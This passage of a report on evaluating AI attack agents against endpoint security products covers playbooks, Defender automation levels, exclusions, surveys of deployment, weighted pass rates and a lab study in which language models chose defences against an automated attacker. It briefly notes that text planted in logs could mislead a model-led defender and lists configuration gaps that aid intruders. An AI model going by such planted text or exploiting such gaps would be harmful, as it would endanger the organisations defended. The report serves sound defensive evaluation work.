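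The study provides less evidence about containment. The research team set off the alerts, and no intruder was moving through the network while the analysts worked. The team measured how quickly and thoroughly people investigated, so its results can't be used to estimate how often a playbook would stop an attack. Johnson and colleagues, whom Bridges and colleagues cite, did use playbooks to respond automatically to a handful of attacks on a test energy system. They showed that the approach can work, but they tested too few attacks to tell how it would perform against an attacker that changes its plan.

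### Letting a model investigate first

An ordinary playbook can follow only the branches its author wrote. Some newer systems have a language model investigate the alert before the software acts. Palo Alto Networks' *Create an automation rule* describes a preview feature, off by default, that lets a rule start an AI agent instead of a playbook. Fatih, Fauzan and colleagues describe a system in *A Hybrid AI-Graph Engine for the All-in-One Automated Security Operations Center (SOC)* that uses a model and a database of known attack methods to suggest response steps for an alert. It took 25 seconds on average over 100 tests, but they measured only its speed, not whether its suggestions were right. The system did not yet carry out the steps it suggested.

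*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) lets a model's conclusion lead to a real block inside a practice network. The model chooses which logs to search, decides whether they confirm an attack and names the address and port to block. It can only read the logs, and the surrounding software limits how many searches it can make and how many results each one returns.

The model can't block anything itself. It has to finish with a report in a fixed format, and the software checks that the report contains the required fields and requests an approved action. In these trials, the only approved action was a network block. If an attacker planted misleading text in the logs, the model might choose the wrong target, but it couldn't wipe a disk or delete an account.

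The researchers also checked whether the target appeared in the logs the model had seen, but only after the trials. During a trial, a correctly formatted report that named an invented address would still have led to a block.

Three models were tested in 18 trials of one ransomware-style attack. In 13, the software applied a block and the attacker got no further than the first machine. The blocks came 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt, not counting the time needed to raise the alert. In the other five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. GPT-5.2 stopped the attack in all six of its trials, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five and GPT-4o mini in two.

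Only one of the five failures came from a decision not to act. In the other four, the model's final answer contained no valid report, so the software rejected it. These four included Claude 3.5 Haiku's only failure, in which it wrote eight reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer. An evaluator who looked only at the stolen files might credit the attacker with skill when the defender had made a formatting error.

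In one successful trial, a web server had two connections to the same outside address. One carried ordinary monitoring data, and the other carried the attacker's commands. The model identified the malicious connection by its program and port, and the software blocked only that one. A fixed rule based on the address alone would have blocked both or neither.

Every trial included an attack, however, so the results can't show how often the system would block a backup or a software update on a normal day. A system that blocked far too readily could have scored just as well. The attack also followed the same scenario each time, so the trials are weaker evidence about an AI attacker that can adapt.

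### Which playbook to test against

A vendor's template is public, so other evaluators can use the same one, and the vendor designed it without the agent under test in mind. But OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need some modification before another organisation can run them. Replacing the template's ticketing system with the one in the range is a minor change, but removing the approval step or widening the trigger changes the defence itself, and the evaluator should report it as a change to the vendor's design.

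Even with an unchanged template, the evaluator must decide who answers the approval email. If nobody does, Microsoft's sample playbook never disables the account, and the test shows almost nothing about containment. The evaluator can run the test twice, once with a scripted approval after a few minutes and once with no answer. Comparing the results shows how much containment depends on an administrator being available to respond.

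A real organisation's playbook gives better evidence about that organisation because it includes the exceptions and approvals its staff use. But it may depend on systems that are hard to copy into a range, and the organisation may not want to publish it. The evaluator also has to check for leftover settings, such as the temporary rule BenjiSec suggests for automatically closing expected incidents during a penetration test. If such a rule is still active when the evaluator copies it into the range, it could close the incidents that should start the playbook.

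An evaluator can also write a playbook for the test. This gives the most control and may be the best way to compare two agents, since nobody else will change the playbook between runs. But the evaluator probably knows how the agent tends to attack and can write triggers to match, perhaps without meaning to. Because the evaluator has made the important decisions, the result is not evidence about vendor automation, even though the playbook runs on a vendor's software.

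## Choosing settings that match how organisations run these products

A playbook is only one of the settings that affect how well a product resists an AI attack agent. An agent that fails at one company may succeed at another with the same Defender licence because an administrator there exempted the backup account from containment. Prinos and Brush count more than 100 baseline policy settings in Microsoft's endpoint product. Even if each had only two options, there would be more than 10³⁰ combinations. An evaluator can test only a few of them, so it helps to know which settings real customers use.

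### The settings that change the opponent

| Setting | What it decides | How it could help the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Automation level | Which actions the product takes alone | A malicious file stays in place while the product waits for approval |
| Rule mode | Whether a rule blocks an action or only records it | The agent reads stored passwords and the rule merely logs it |
| Exclusion list | Which accounts, addresses and machines the product may not contain | The agent steals an exempt account |
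| Coverage | Which machines run the software | The agent works from an old server without it |
| Approval steps | Which playbook actions wait for a person | The agent finishes before anyone replies |
| Licence tier | Which features the customer has | Containment isn't available at all |
| Cloud-delivered protection | Whether the software uses the vendor's latest cloud intelligence | The software misses a threat that the vendor identified that morning |
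| Staffing hours | When someone can approve actions or investigate | An alert at 2 a.m. waits until 9 |

Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes five automation levels for Defender for Endpoint. At the full level, the product cleans up malicious files without approval. At the lowest, it doesn't investigate or clean up automatically. The three levels between them require approval for all files, for files in core system folders, or for files outside temporary folders. If an agent saves a password stealer in an ordinary program folder, Defender can remove it at once at the core-folders level but must wait for approval at the temporary-folders level. An approval request lapses after seven days and then counts as refused.

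These levels mostly concern files. Containment of machines and accounts works differently. Microsoft states that attack disruption can start without manual approval at a semi-automatic level, and that to exempt a group of machines from containment, the customer must choose "no automated response". However, Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* mentions automatic containment of devices only under the full level. An evaluator planning to use a semi-automatic level should first run a simple scripted attack to see whether Defender contains anything.

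Customers can also exempt individual accounts, IP addresses or IP ranges. A carelessly chosen range could exempt an entire office. To turn attack disruption off altogether, customers have to open a support case with Microsoft and explain why.

The licence matters because Microsoft offers attack disruption only with certain subscriptions. Microsoft 365 E5 and the company's small-business product qualify, but the cheaper E3 package needs an add-on. A firm with plain E3 and no qualifying product would therefore be a much easier target than a lab with E5.

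Switching off cloud-delivered protection makes the defences under test more stable but less realistic. Prinos and Brush switched it off because Microsoft could change its cloud intelligence during their study. But CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists it as a prerequisite for Microsoft's attack surface reduction rules, which block behaviour that attackers often rely on, so a test without it matches the settings of fewer well-run companies.

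### When the default differs from practice

Evaluators often keep the vendor's default, but it can be stronger or weaker than what a typical customer runs.

Defender's automation level can be stronger in a test lab than in the organisation the lab represents. The default is full automation only for customers who joined on or after 16 August 2020 and have not defined their own device groups. For those who joined earlier, the default is to require approval for all files. Microsoft later moved some of them to full automation. *Automation defaults are changing* (israelcohen, 2021) announced the move for customers who had opted into preview features. Microsoft did not change levels that customers had set for their own device groups. A lab set up today therefore starts at full automation, while a manufacturer that bought the product in 2018 may still have a queue of approval requests that nobody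 reads.

With attack surface reduction rules, by contrast, a new installation may block less than one at a company that has finished rolling them out. In Prinos and Brush's setup, these rules were off until someone deployed them. Microsoft advises customers to run all the rules in audit mode first, which only logs activity, and to look for legitimate programs that the rules would have blocked. Customers then add exclusions for those programs and switch the rules to block mode, one group of machines at a time. Prinos and Brush attribute a 30-day audit period to Microsoft's guidance, but Microsoft's current testing guide sets no fixed number of days.

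Microsoft makes an exception for three standard rules, which customers can usually put straight into block mode. CISA lists them as rules against stealing passwords from the Windows login process, abusing flawed but officially signed drivers, and using a Windows management feature to survive a restart. An evaluator who leaves every rule in log-only mode for a month is therefore more cautious than Microsoft recommends.

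Customers don't always follow the guidance, either. CIAOPS's *Making Attack Surface Reduction Rules Actually Work in Microsoft 365* describes two common failures. Some companies set every rule to block, break their own scripts and then disable all the rules. Others leave the rules in audit mode indefinitely because they never read the logs. This is one consultant's impression, so it can't show how many companies do either, but both are plausible configurations to test.

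Defaults also change. Microsoft's *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026) announced that from early September 2026 automated investigation on endpoints would run as part of the antivirus software instead of as a separate process, and that playbooks that start an investigation would stop working. *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026), published by Everywan, a company that sells managed security, reported that Microsoft's documentation still listed the same five levels on 31 August. If an evaluator writes only "default settings", readers can't tell which version of the product the agent faced. Including the test date and an exported copy of the settings solves most of that problem.

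### What organisations switch on

The most direct evidence comes from the SANS Institute's surveys of security staff, which security vendors sponsor. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) asked whether organisations had built automated response into their operations. Of roughly 300 respondents, 13% said fully, 66% partially and 15% not at all, while the rest were unsure. A year earlier, 16% had said fully. Lemon suggests that caution about false alarms and business disruption explains the fall, but a three-point change in a sample this small could easily be chance.

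Automation varied with organisation size. At least 24% of large enterprises reported full automation, while most of the fully manual organisations were smaller. Banking, technology and cybersecurity firms made up just over half the sample, so the figures may overstate automation at the average company.

Lemon asked about an organisation's operations as a whole, so an evaluator can't read the 13% as the share of Defender customers on full automation. A company might leave Defender on full automation, handle every cloud alert by hand and answer "partially". Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a lab that runs every response automatically is typical.

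Lemon also asked how quickly organisations contain or establish the extent of a confirmed threat: 3% said within seconds, 40% within minutes and 38% within hours. An evaluator can use these answers to decide when a scripted administrator should reply to an approval request, although in a one-hour attack run a reply that takes hours has the same effect as no reply.

*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% of security operations centres run around the clock, and that the most common size for a fully staffed centre is two to ten people. Keeping one analyst on duty all week takes 168 hours, or a little over four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave. A small team can therefore have only one analyst on duty at 3 a.m., or rely on an outside firm. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), which covers 444 practitioners, reports that organisations often hand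 off-hours monitoring to a third party or use one to sort alerts before passing them to internal staff. If the outside analyst can see an approval request but isn't allowed to answer it, round-the-clock monitoring won't shorten the wait for approval much.

Many organisations have gaps in their monitoring. In Crowley's 2026 survey, only 45% of respondents fully or partly monitored non-traditional equipment, such as industrial controllers and internet-connected devices. Security leaders most often named a lack of visibility across the whole organisation as the main barrier to making full use of their security operations centre. In the same report, SANS instructor Maxim Deweerdt describes working mostly with teams that have planned their endpoint coverage carefully but only assumed that their accounts are covered.

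A real intrusion shows why tests should include such gaps. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes attackers who tried to extract passwords from many machines at once. Defender contained the account they were using. They then obtained a domain administrator's credentials, possibly from machines that did not run Defender, and immediately tried to log in to a domain controller from a device they controlled.

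The vendor Tines surveyed 70 security leaders and practitioners and published the results as sponsored content in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn't* (2026). It found that 64% used AI for detection, but only 26% used it for containment, such as isolating a machine or disabling an account. Tines sells automation and acknowledges that the sample does not represent the industry, but the gap fits Lemon's finding that most organisations automate only part of their response.

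These figures still don't show how many companies exempt their backup accounts or have finished moving their rules to block mode. The surveys can support a broad category such as "partly automated", but a particular organisation has to supply the details.

### Why security teams hold back

An automated mistake can do more harm than a missed alert. Tines gives the example of suspicious activity on an account that supports payment processing. Disabling the account might stop an intruder but also stop customers from paying. The software may identify the threat correctly and still take an action the business would have refused. Somebody has to know which services use the account and decide in advance how much disruption is acceptable.

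The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a broader version of this argument in September 2026. In *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, 2026), Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives the reasoning. An attacker's software gets a clear signal of success because the malware either connects back or doesn't. Defensive software often gets no such signal. If it disables an account and the account goes quiet, it may have stopped an attack or only locked out an employee.

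An attacker may also lose nothing when an attack fails, while a defensive mistake can harm the live systems that the organisation depends on. A bad firewall rule, for example, can cause the outage that the defender wanted to prevent. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and be accountable for it, and points out that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that takes down the same systems.

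The NCSC suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one receptionist's laptop does well on most of these because it affects one person, the rest of the firm can carry on, and an operator can release the laptop in minutes. Disabling the payment account does badly on at least three because it could affect every customer, the service is critical, and the company can't recover sales lost in the meantime. A sensible company might automate isolating the laptop but require approval to disable the account, which would put it among Lemon's "partially" automated majority.

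Chismon is writing mainly about AI agents that defend a network, which are less predictable than a vendor's established containment feature. Chismon also argues from experience and does not measure how often automation causes outages. Microsoft, by contrast, recommends full automation to all customers of its own product. It reports that customers using full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than those at lower automation levels. This vendor figure measures file removal, so it has little bearing on the risk of suspending the wrong account. Customers who choose full automation may also differ in other ways, such as running the software on more machines.

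Defender already limits its own blocks on critical servers. In 2026 Microsoft previewed a feature that also lets customers specify which remote response actions Defender may take on those servers, and said many organisations had wanted more control.

Companies are most reluctant to automate action against the servers and accounts that keep the business running, so their exemptions often cover what an intruder wants. If an evaluator exempts three randomly chosen laptops instead, it will probably make no difference to the agent. Exempting the backup system's account is more realistic and could change the result of every run.

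### What independent product tests can supply

Most product tests don't show how organisations configure these products. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs the best-known tests, which expose vendors' products to imitations of attacks by real groups. Prinos and Brush point out that the public results do not disclose the policy changes that vendors make to improve their scores. A high score may therefore come from a configuration that no customer uses, and an evaluator can't reproduce it. Vendors have a reason to choose aggressive settings for these tests, because the product can't interrupt any employees' work.

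The results remain useful for learning how detection works. Shen and colleagues, whom Prinos and Brush cite, analysed about 16,400 detection results from 37 vendors in MITRE's tests. They concluded that a product must connect the steps of an attack before it can act with confidence. An evaluator who installs the endpoint software without the identity and email products may therefore weaken containment as well as detection.

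AVLab, a Polish testing organisation, is more open about its settings. Its *Detailed EDR_XDR Solutions Overview* (2026) covers Elastic Defend, which AVLab tested between March and June 2026. In the first phase, AVLab ran the product in detect-only mode so that the attack could finish and the testers could see what the product recorded. In the second phase, AVLab ran it with default settings against eight attack scenarios, two of which used an AI model to choose the next steps. AVLab kept the built-in antivirus on because a real company would, and allowed itself to extend the default logging.

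AVLab found that the product recorded enough to reconstruct the attacks, although analysts sometimes had to check the links between machines themselves. Its certificate measures this kind of visibility, not how often a product isolates a machine in time. AVLab also warns that a small lab lacks the scale and odd configurations of a network with thousands of machines, and it ran separate attack stages instead of complete campaigns. Its results therefore can't replace a test in which an AI agent tries again after losing an account.

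They can still help an evaluator check an installation. If AVLab saw an alert for a technique at default settings and the evaluator's copy of the same version raises none, something is probably wrong with the range. It would be better to find that out before concluding that the agent evaded detection.

Virkud and colleagues, also cited by Prinos and Brush, found in 2024 that the detection rules of three products covered about 48% to 55% of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue of attacks. A product that had a rule for a technique could still miss a real attack that used it.

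### Three configurations to test

No single configuration can represent all customers, so an evaluator should test at least three: the vendor's default, a documented real deployment and a strict setting. For a Defender range, they might look like this.

| Setting | Vendor default | Documented deployment | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation level | As a new customer receives it | As the organisation has it | Full |
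| Attack surface rules | As installed | The organisation's mix of block and log-only | All in block mode |
| Exclusions | None | The organisation's own list | None |
| Machines without the software | None | The same kinds and proportion as in the organisation | None |
| Playbook approvals | The vendor's template | The organisation's own steps | None; actions run immediately |
| Licence | The cheapest that includes automatic containment | The organisation's | The highest tier |
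| Cloud-delivered protection | As installed | As the organisation has it | On |
| Staff | Nobody replies | Scripted replies at the organisation's usual speed | Nobody needed for approvals |

The vendor's default setting is the easiest for other evaluators to reproduce, at least until the vendor changes it. The strict setting shows what the product can do when the customer accepts every interruption. A lab test understates this disruption because the lab has no users to interrupt. To measure it, the evaluator can run ordinary office activity alongside the attack and count the legitimate accounts that the product blocks. Few companies would keep the strict setting for long if it locked out two technicians every afternoon.

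The documented deployment takes the most work. Ideally, an organisation exports its settings, removes names and addresses, and explains who approves what and how quickly. It may be reluctant to publish its exclusion list, which would help an intruder. In that case the evaluator can publish the number and kinds of exemptions, such as "two service accounts and one domain controller", and keep the exact list private.

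If no organisation will share its settings, the evaluator can build a composite from published evidence. It might use a semi-automatic level, exempt one backup account, leave one old server without the software and have a scripted administrator approve requests after ten minutes. The evaluator should call this a composite, since nobody has shown that any company uses exactly these settings. For a claim about small firms, it makes sense to add a fourth configuration with no automated response, because Lemon found that smaller organisations are most likely to respond entirely by hand.

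### Combining the pass rates

Testing three configurations gives three pass rates, but readers will probably want a single figure. The evaluator can calculate one by multiplying each pass rate by the share of organisations that run a similar configuration, then adding the results.

In an invented example, an AI attack agent passes in 20% of runs against the strict setting, 70% against the vendor default and 90% against the documented deployment, where it finds an exempt backup account. The evaluator guesses that half of the organisations of interest resemble the strict setting, three in ten the default and two in ten the documented deployment. The overall pass rate is then:

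0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.2 × 90% = 10% + 21% + 18% = 49%

The agent appears to succeed about half the time, but that figure depends on a guess about what share of organisations use each setting. Other guesses give quite different success rates from the same runs.

| Share like strict (20% pass) | Share like default (70% pass) | Share like documented deployment (90% pass) | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
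| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.13 | 0.87 | 0 | 64% |
| 0.13 | 0 | 0.87 | 81% |

The last two rows use Lemon's 13% for full automation as a rough share for the strict setting. Depending on how the other organisations are split across the remaining settings, the overall rate is between 64% and 81%, well above the original 49%. With Lemon's 24% for large enterprises, the range is 58% to 73%. Even 13% may be too high, since some of those who reported full automation may have kept the default.

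In this calculation, the overall rate depends most on the share of organisations running the strict setting. Moving ten percentage points of organisations from the strict setting to the documented deployment raises the rate by seven points. Moving them from the default instead raises it by only two, because the agent does well against both the default and the documented deployment. An evaluator with limited research time should therefore find out first how many organisations run strict settings.

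Taking the shares from Cisco's *Relentless Defense* (2026), a vendor's survey of 8,000 practitioners, would make the calculation look better founded than it is. The survey sorts defenders into four levels, with 8% at the top, then 39%, 41% and 12%, but half of the score measures friction, such as disconnected teams and skill gaps. A team can have plenty of friction and still run its endpoint product on full automation.

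Even accurate shares would show how common each configuration is among organisations, not how often it is attacked. Intruders who can try many companies may spend most of their effort on the weakly protected ones, in which case their success rate would be closer to 90% than to the average. A bank that knows it runs strict settings should look at the 20% figure instead of the average. The evaluator should therefore publish each configuration's pass rate and the shares alongside the combined figure, so that readers can recalculate it with their own shares.

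## Running the test and restoring the range, with a worked case

Pass rates are comparable across configurations only if every run starts from the same state. In an undefended range, the evaluator can ensure this by restoring each machine from a saved copy. That isn't enough with a product like Defender, which keeps alerts, risk scores and containment decisions in the vendor's cloud. The product can still treat the restored machines as compromised.

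The evaluator therefore has to check the machines and their security software, set the configuration, run the attack, export the attacker's and defender's records, remove what the run left behind, and repeat. Prinos and Brush automated most of these steps in their lab, and their results show how much can go wrong when a step is incomplete.

### The lab, the attacker and the purpose of the study

Prinos and Brush extended Game of Active Directory, a practice network that the security company Orange Cyberdefense publishes. Active Directory is the Windows system that manages a company's accounts and machines. Their version had three domain controllers, three other Windows servers, one Windows workstation and one Linux machine. The machines belonged to two directories joined by a trust link, so an attacker who took over the first still had to steal more credentials or exploit the link to reach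 the second. Another machine ran NodeZero and relayed the researchers' own commands.

Because the original network is public, a model's training data may include descriptions of it. An evaluator who reuses the network to test an AI attack agent should at least change the account names and passwords, and preferably the route to the objective.

NodeZero chains steps together as a human intruder would, but it is a commercial testing product, not a frontier AI model. It started with the same credentials every time, but the order and timing of its steps and the credentials it reused varied from run to run.

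The study was designed to test AI defenders. Each of four experiments began with a baseline run in which Defender had none of the customer-set rules under study. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, a small open-weight security model, then worked separately from that baseline. Each model read the records of the last attack and chose new settings from a catalogue of 26, with a limit on the number of changes per round. NodeZero then attacked again. In six of the eight trials, the models ended with the same three protections. Two of these were attack surface reduction rules, one that guards passwords held by the Windows login process and one that restricts starting programs by remote command.

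The 20 runs, four baselines and 16 later attacks, took place over nine days. Automated response stayed at the full level throughout, so there was no control arm. The published results include counts of events and blocks but not the number of runs in which NodeZero reached an objective, so they can't give a pass rate for NodeZero, let alone for a frontier model. They give much more information about what Defender did from one run to the next.

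### Checking the range and setting the configuration

Before each experiment, the researchers' control program ran seven checks at once. For example, it confirmed that it could reach every machine, that Defender was healthy on each one, that its own logins to outside services still worked, and that no other attack was waiting to start. It could fix some faults itself, for instance by restarting an unresponsive machine. An experiment could take hours, and a bad start could waste that time.

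The experiment stopped when a machine was no longer enrolled in Defender, but old alerts and a raised risk score only produced a warning. These should also stop a test of an attack agent, because they can determine the result before the agent runs a command.

Containment may fail even when the software on every machine is healthy, so a short scripted attack is a useful check at any automation level, as long as the evaluator cleans up afterwards. Discovering a missing licence or prerequisite now wastes much less work than discovering it after 20 runs.

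Next, the control program applied the same starting configuration to all the machines. After every change, it waited for restarts to finish and for the new settings to reach each machine. Without this wait, the agent may face the old settings for the first few minutes, which could be long enough for a fast agent to steal a password. It also helps to read the settings back from each machine and save them with the run's records, because the console may list a setting as active when it hasn't reached every machine.

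In the lab, NodeZero and the researchers' management commands shared a machine, so if Defender had blocked that machine's address, the researchers could have lost access too. Remote management also looks much like lateral movement. It is safer to manage the range through the cloud host's or virtualisation software's own controls, which still work when a machine has lost its network connection. Exempting the management account from containment would also keep the evaluator connected, but it would create a powerful account that the product is not allowed to contain, and the agent might find it.

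Once the attack starts, the evaluator should leave the range alone until the agent reaches its objective or uses up a time or command limit fixed in advance. The run should continue after the first containment, even when each run takes two hours, because an agent that loses one account may still find another. Stopping early would record the attack as a failure before the product had stopped it.

### Exporting both sides' records

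The evaluator needs the attacker's records as well as the defender's. Prinos and Brush collected NodeZero's log of each action and its outcome, Defender's records from Microsoft's cloud, and the Windows event logs on the machines themselves. The Windows logs filled some gaps because they include events that don't reliably reach the cloud. Software then matched attack steps to Defender's records by machine and time, allowing for delays and differences between clocks.

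An AI attack agent's full transcript is the equivalent of NodeZero's log. It includes every command, its output, the time, and any reasoning the model wrote down. The control program should save the transcript outside the range, where the agent can't change it.

Restoring a machine erases its event log, so the evaluator has to copy the log first. The cloud records last longer, but Microsoft lets customers search only up to 30 days of raw data. By the end of a two-month campaign, the first month's records would no longer be searchable.

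Even an export made promptly is incomplete, because Defender limits the data it collects to reduce noise and protect performance, according to Microsoft's documentation. Customers can turn on hourly summaries that cover more kinds of events. A summary can help establish that something happened, but it won't show which of two events in the same hour came first.

In the search tool that evaluators are likely to use, Microsoft reports events from attack surface reduction rules only once an hour for each process (a running copy of a program), with the time of the first occurrence. If a rule blocks the same process at 10:05, 10:20 and 10:50, the tool shows a single event, at 10:05. An evaluator who looks for a block within a minute of each attempt will find the first one and conclude that the other two attempts succeeded.

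In the lab, neither of the two rules logged a block within 60 seconds of a matching NodeZero action. The median gaps were between eight and 24 minutes. Prinos and Brush looked at which programs had triggered the rules and found a different explanation for each, although the gaps alone would suggest that the rules never stopped anything.

The password rule logged 55 events while NodeZero made 370 attempts to steal credentials. Most of these events had nothing to do with the attack. The ordinary Windows program that hosts background services produced 38 of them, and the cloud host's software produced others. The rule against remote commands logged 47 events while NodeZero made 66 attempts. The largest group came from processes that NodeZero's commands had started, and some came from NodeZero's own programs. This rule seems to have caught real attack steps, and the hourly limit may have hidden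 more. Dividing events by attempts gives 15% for the password rule and 71% for the remote-command rule, but neither figure is a block rate.

The researchers also looked for blocks that Defender had failed to record. They found 15 actions in which NodeZero's attack program had reached its target but something had prevented it from running. Defender had logged a block on the same machine within five minutes for 13 of these, but no matching block for the other two. Two in 15 is 13%, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Some of the 13 matches may also be coincidences, because in a run with hundreds of blocks, an unrelated one could easily fall within five minutes of a failed action.

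### Clearing what the last run left behind

In Prinos and Brush's early trials, old alerts raised the machines' risk scores, so one run affected the next, an effect called carry-over. Defender contained lab accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's password theft and lateral movement before these steps could produce any records, and several consecutive runs came back almost empty.

Somebody who saw only those runs might have thought Defender performed impressively. The same mistake could distort a comparison between two attack agents. If the evaluator runs agent A in the morning and agent B in the afternoon without clearing the alerts, B faces a product that is already more easily triggered and will probably score worse, even if B is the better attacker.

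The researchers' automated clean-up removed the rules that the AI defenders had deployed, closed open alerts and incidents, and released isolated machines. Microsoft offered no way for software to release a contained user, so a person had to do it in the web portal, a step that is easy to forget.

An evaluator testing an AI attack agent has to clear more than this, because the agent may leave behind things its operators didn't expect.

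| What may remain | Effect on the next run | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open alerts and incidents | The product may act much sooner | Close them and check that risk scores have fallen |
| Isolated machines | The agent can't reach them | Release them |
| Contained or disabled accounts | The agent's first account fails immediately | Release or re-enable them, by hand if necessary |
| Changed rules or exclusions | The opponent is different | Reapply the saved settings and read them back |
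| The agent's files, new accounts and scheduled programs | The next agent inherits a foothold | Restore the machines and the account directory |
| Changed passwords | Credentials planted in the range no longer work | Restore the directory and test one login |
| Anything the agent left outside the range | Later agents may find it | Block outside access; search the transcript for leftovers |

Evaluators should restore all the Windows machines together, from copies taken at the same moment. A Windows machine shares a password with its domain controller and changes it from time to time, so copies taken at different times may hold different passwords, and the machine may then be unable to log in. An agent or a careless tester could mistake a server broken in this way for a well-defended one.

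An evaluator can repeat an experiment that starts from a clean range, but not one that starts from an unspecified set of old alerts. A clean range may be less realistic, since many companies have old alerts that nobody has closed, and their products may react faster as a result. To measure the effect of earlier attacks, the evaluator could let each agent attack twice, clearing the range before the first attempt but not before the second. This would also be useful in practice, since a real intruder who fails may well try again the next day.

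### When the product changes between runs

Clean-up can't stop the vendor from changing the product. Prinos and Brush counted containment events, each of which records one blocked attempt by a contained account, such as an attempt to open a file on another machine. For the baseline and for the last run of each trial, the table gives their counts of blocked file access and blocked remote procedure calls, which are requests that one Windows machine sends to a program on another.

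| Experiment | Full clean-up between runs | Baseline | Last run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Last run, Foundation-Sec-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 991 | 305 | 303 |
| 2 | No | 111 | 387 | 86 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | Yes | 71 | 34 | 924 |

The study is inconsistent about the order of its first two baseline runs, which used the same settings. The text gives 18 May as the date of the run with 111 events and 20 May as the date of the run with 991, but the results table lists 991 events for the first experiment and 111 for the second.

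The order affects the explanation. Leftover alerts could explain much of a rise in the count, since the team hadn't yet begun full clean-up between runs. They are a poor explanation for a fall, because more leftover alerts should have made Defender quicker to act. The blocked remote procedure calls in the table were also among the event types that first appeared during the study, so part of any rise may come from Defender starting to log or block them.

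The AI defenders' choices don't explain the changes either. In the first experiment, the counts fell by nearly 700 after both models had made their choices. In the second, they rose by 276 in one trial and fell by 25 in the other, although the models had settled on much the same rules. With only one experiment, it would have been easy to credit or blame the rules for the change in the counts.

After the second experiment, the researchers began a full clean-up between all runs, and the next two baselines had only 2 and 71 events. They attribute the drop to the clean-up, which is plausible given the empty early runs. But a change by Microsoft at about the same time could have caused the same drop, and four baselines are too few to tell which explanation is right.

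The 924 events in the last experiment are harder to explain. Foundation-Sec-8B's only decision was to disable a protection that was already off, so the settings were in practice the same as in the baseline. The count still rose 13-fold, even though the team had its full clean-up in place. NodeZero may have taken a route that involved far more file access. Or an earlier containment of its starting account may still have been in force, since someone had to lift it by hand and the study doesn't report whether anyone did. Whatever the cause, the clean-up didn't make the runs alike.

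Scheduling matters because a product's behaviour may change during a test. If an evaluator tests three configurations, with ten runs and another ten control runs for each, the test will have 60 runs. If each run takes two hours, and export and clean-up take one more, a single range will be busy for 180 hours, or seven and a half days without a break. That is long enough for a change like the one in Defender's behaviour in the lab, which happened within two days.

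If the evaluator finishes one configuration before starting the next, a change in the product could look like a difference between configurations. Alternating the configurations spreads the effect of the change across all of them. Likewise, when comparing two agents, running A and B in turn each day is safer than giving A the first week and B the second. Several copies of the range would shorten the campaign, but each copy needs its own customer account with the vendor, or alerts from one may affect the others.

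A fixed reference attack can help detect changes in the vendor's automated response. Each morning, before the agent's first run, the evaluator launches the same short attack script and notes how long containment takes. If the delay has been about three minutes all week and drops to 30 seconds on Friday, something has changed, and the evaluator can report the runs before and after Friday separately. The script also leaves alerts, so the range needs another clean-up before the agent starts.

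### Hundreds of blocks from one decision

Prinos and Brush also traced each block to the part of Defender that made it. Rules chosen by the AI defenders accounted for 1.8% of the blocks in Claude Sonnet 4.6's trials and 0.7% in Foundation-Sec-8B's. Automatic containment, which neither model controlled, accounted for the rest.

These percentages understate what the rules did. They pool all the runs, so the few with hundreds of containment events dominate. In the third experiment, rules made five of the seven blocks in Claude's trial. If each of the four experiments counts equally, the rules' average share rises to 22% for Claude and 7% for Foundation-Sec-8B. The hourly limit on rule events also lowers the rules' share, because Defender logs containment events without a limit.

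Many blocks can follow from one decision, which is a deeper problem with counting them. After the baselines, nearly all the containment applied to NodeZero's starting account, while even an account named "administrator" was not contained.

One contained account could fill a log. Suppose Defender contains a receptionist's account at minute 20, and the attacker's software keeps using it to try 100 shared files on each of three servers. The log gains 300 blocks. A more careful attacker might notice the first refusal, switch to another account and produce only one block. Defender would look 300 times as active against the first attacker, although it contained the same account in both cases and the second attacker may have gone on to steal the data.

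An evaluator should therefore keep a separate record of which accounts and machines the product contained, and when. In the lab, this record would have reduced hundreds of events to about one account in each run that had containment. It would also have made the gap in the defence obvious, since NodeZero had other accounts that still worked.

The researchers used the same starting account in all their runs, and they warn that a different one might have produced different results. Defender may have classified that account as suspicious because of how NodeZero used it early in each attack, or because of the account itself. Evaluators can find out which by giving the agent a clerk's account in some runs and a technician's in others.

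The study's detection percentages don't show what share of NodeZero's steps Defender detected. In the baseline and last runs, between 86% and 100% of the events had a detection attached, while Defender prevented at most about 15%. The tables behind these percentages contain up to 4,260 events for a single run, but NodeZero logged only about 2,388 actions across the whole study. Most of the events must therefore come from another source, presumably Defender's own records, and those events would naturally have a detection attached.

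### Keeping the product online and the agent inside

Defender combines its signals and issues containment commands from Microsoft's cloud. If the evaluator disconnects the range from the internet, the software on each machine can still apply its local rules, but the test no longer includes the automatic containment it was meant to measure. Playbooks that rely on outside services may also fail.

Prinos and Brush kept their machines connected but switched off cloud-delivered protection and the sending of file samples to Microsoft. The containment service is separate from these features, so it kept running, and its behaviour still changed. Switching the features off therefore removed part of the defence without keeping the rest constant.

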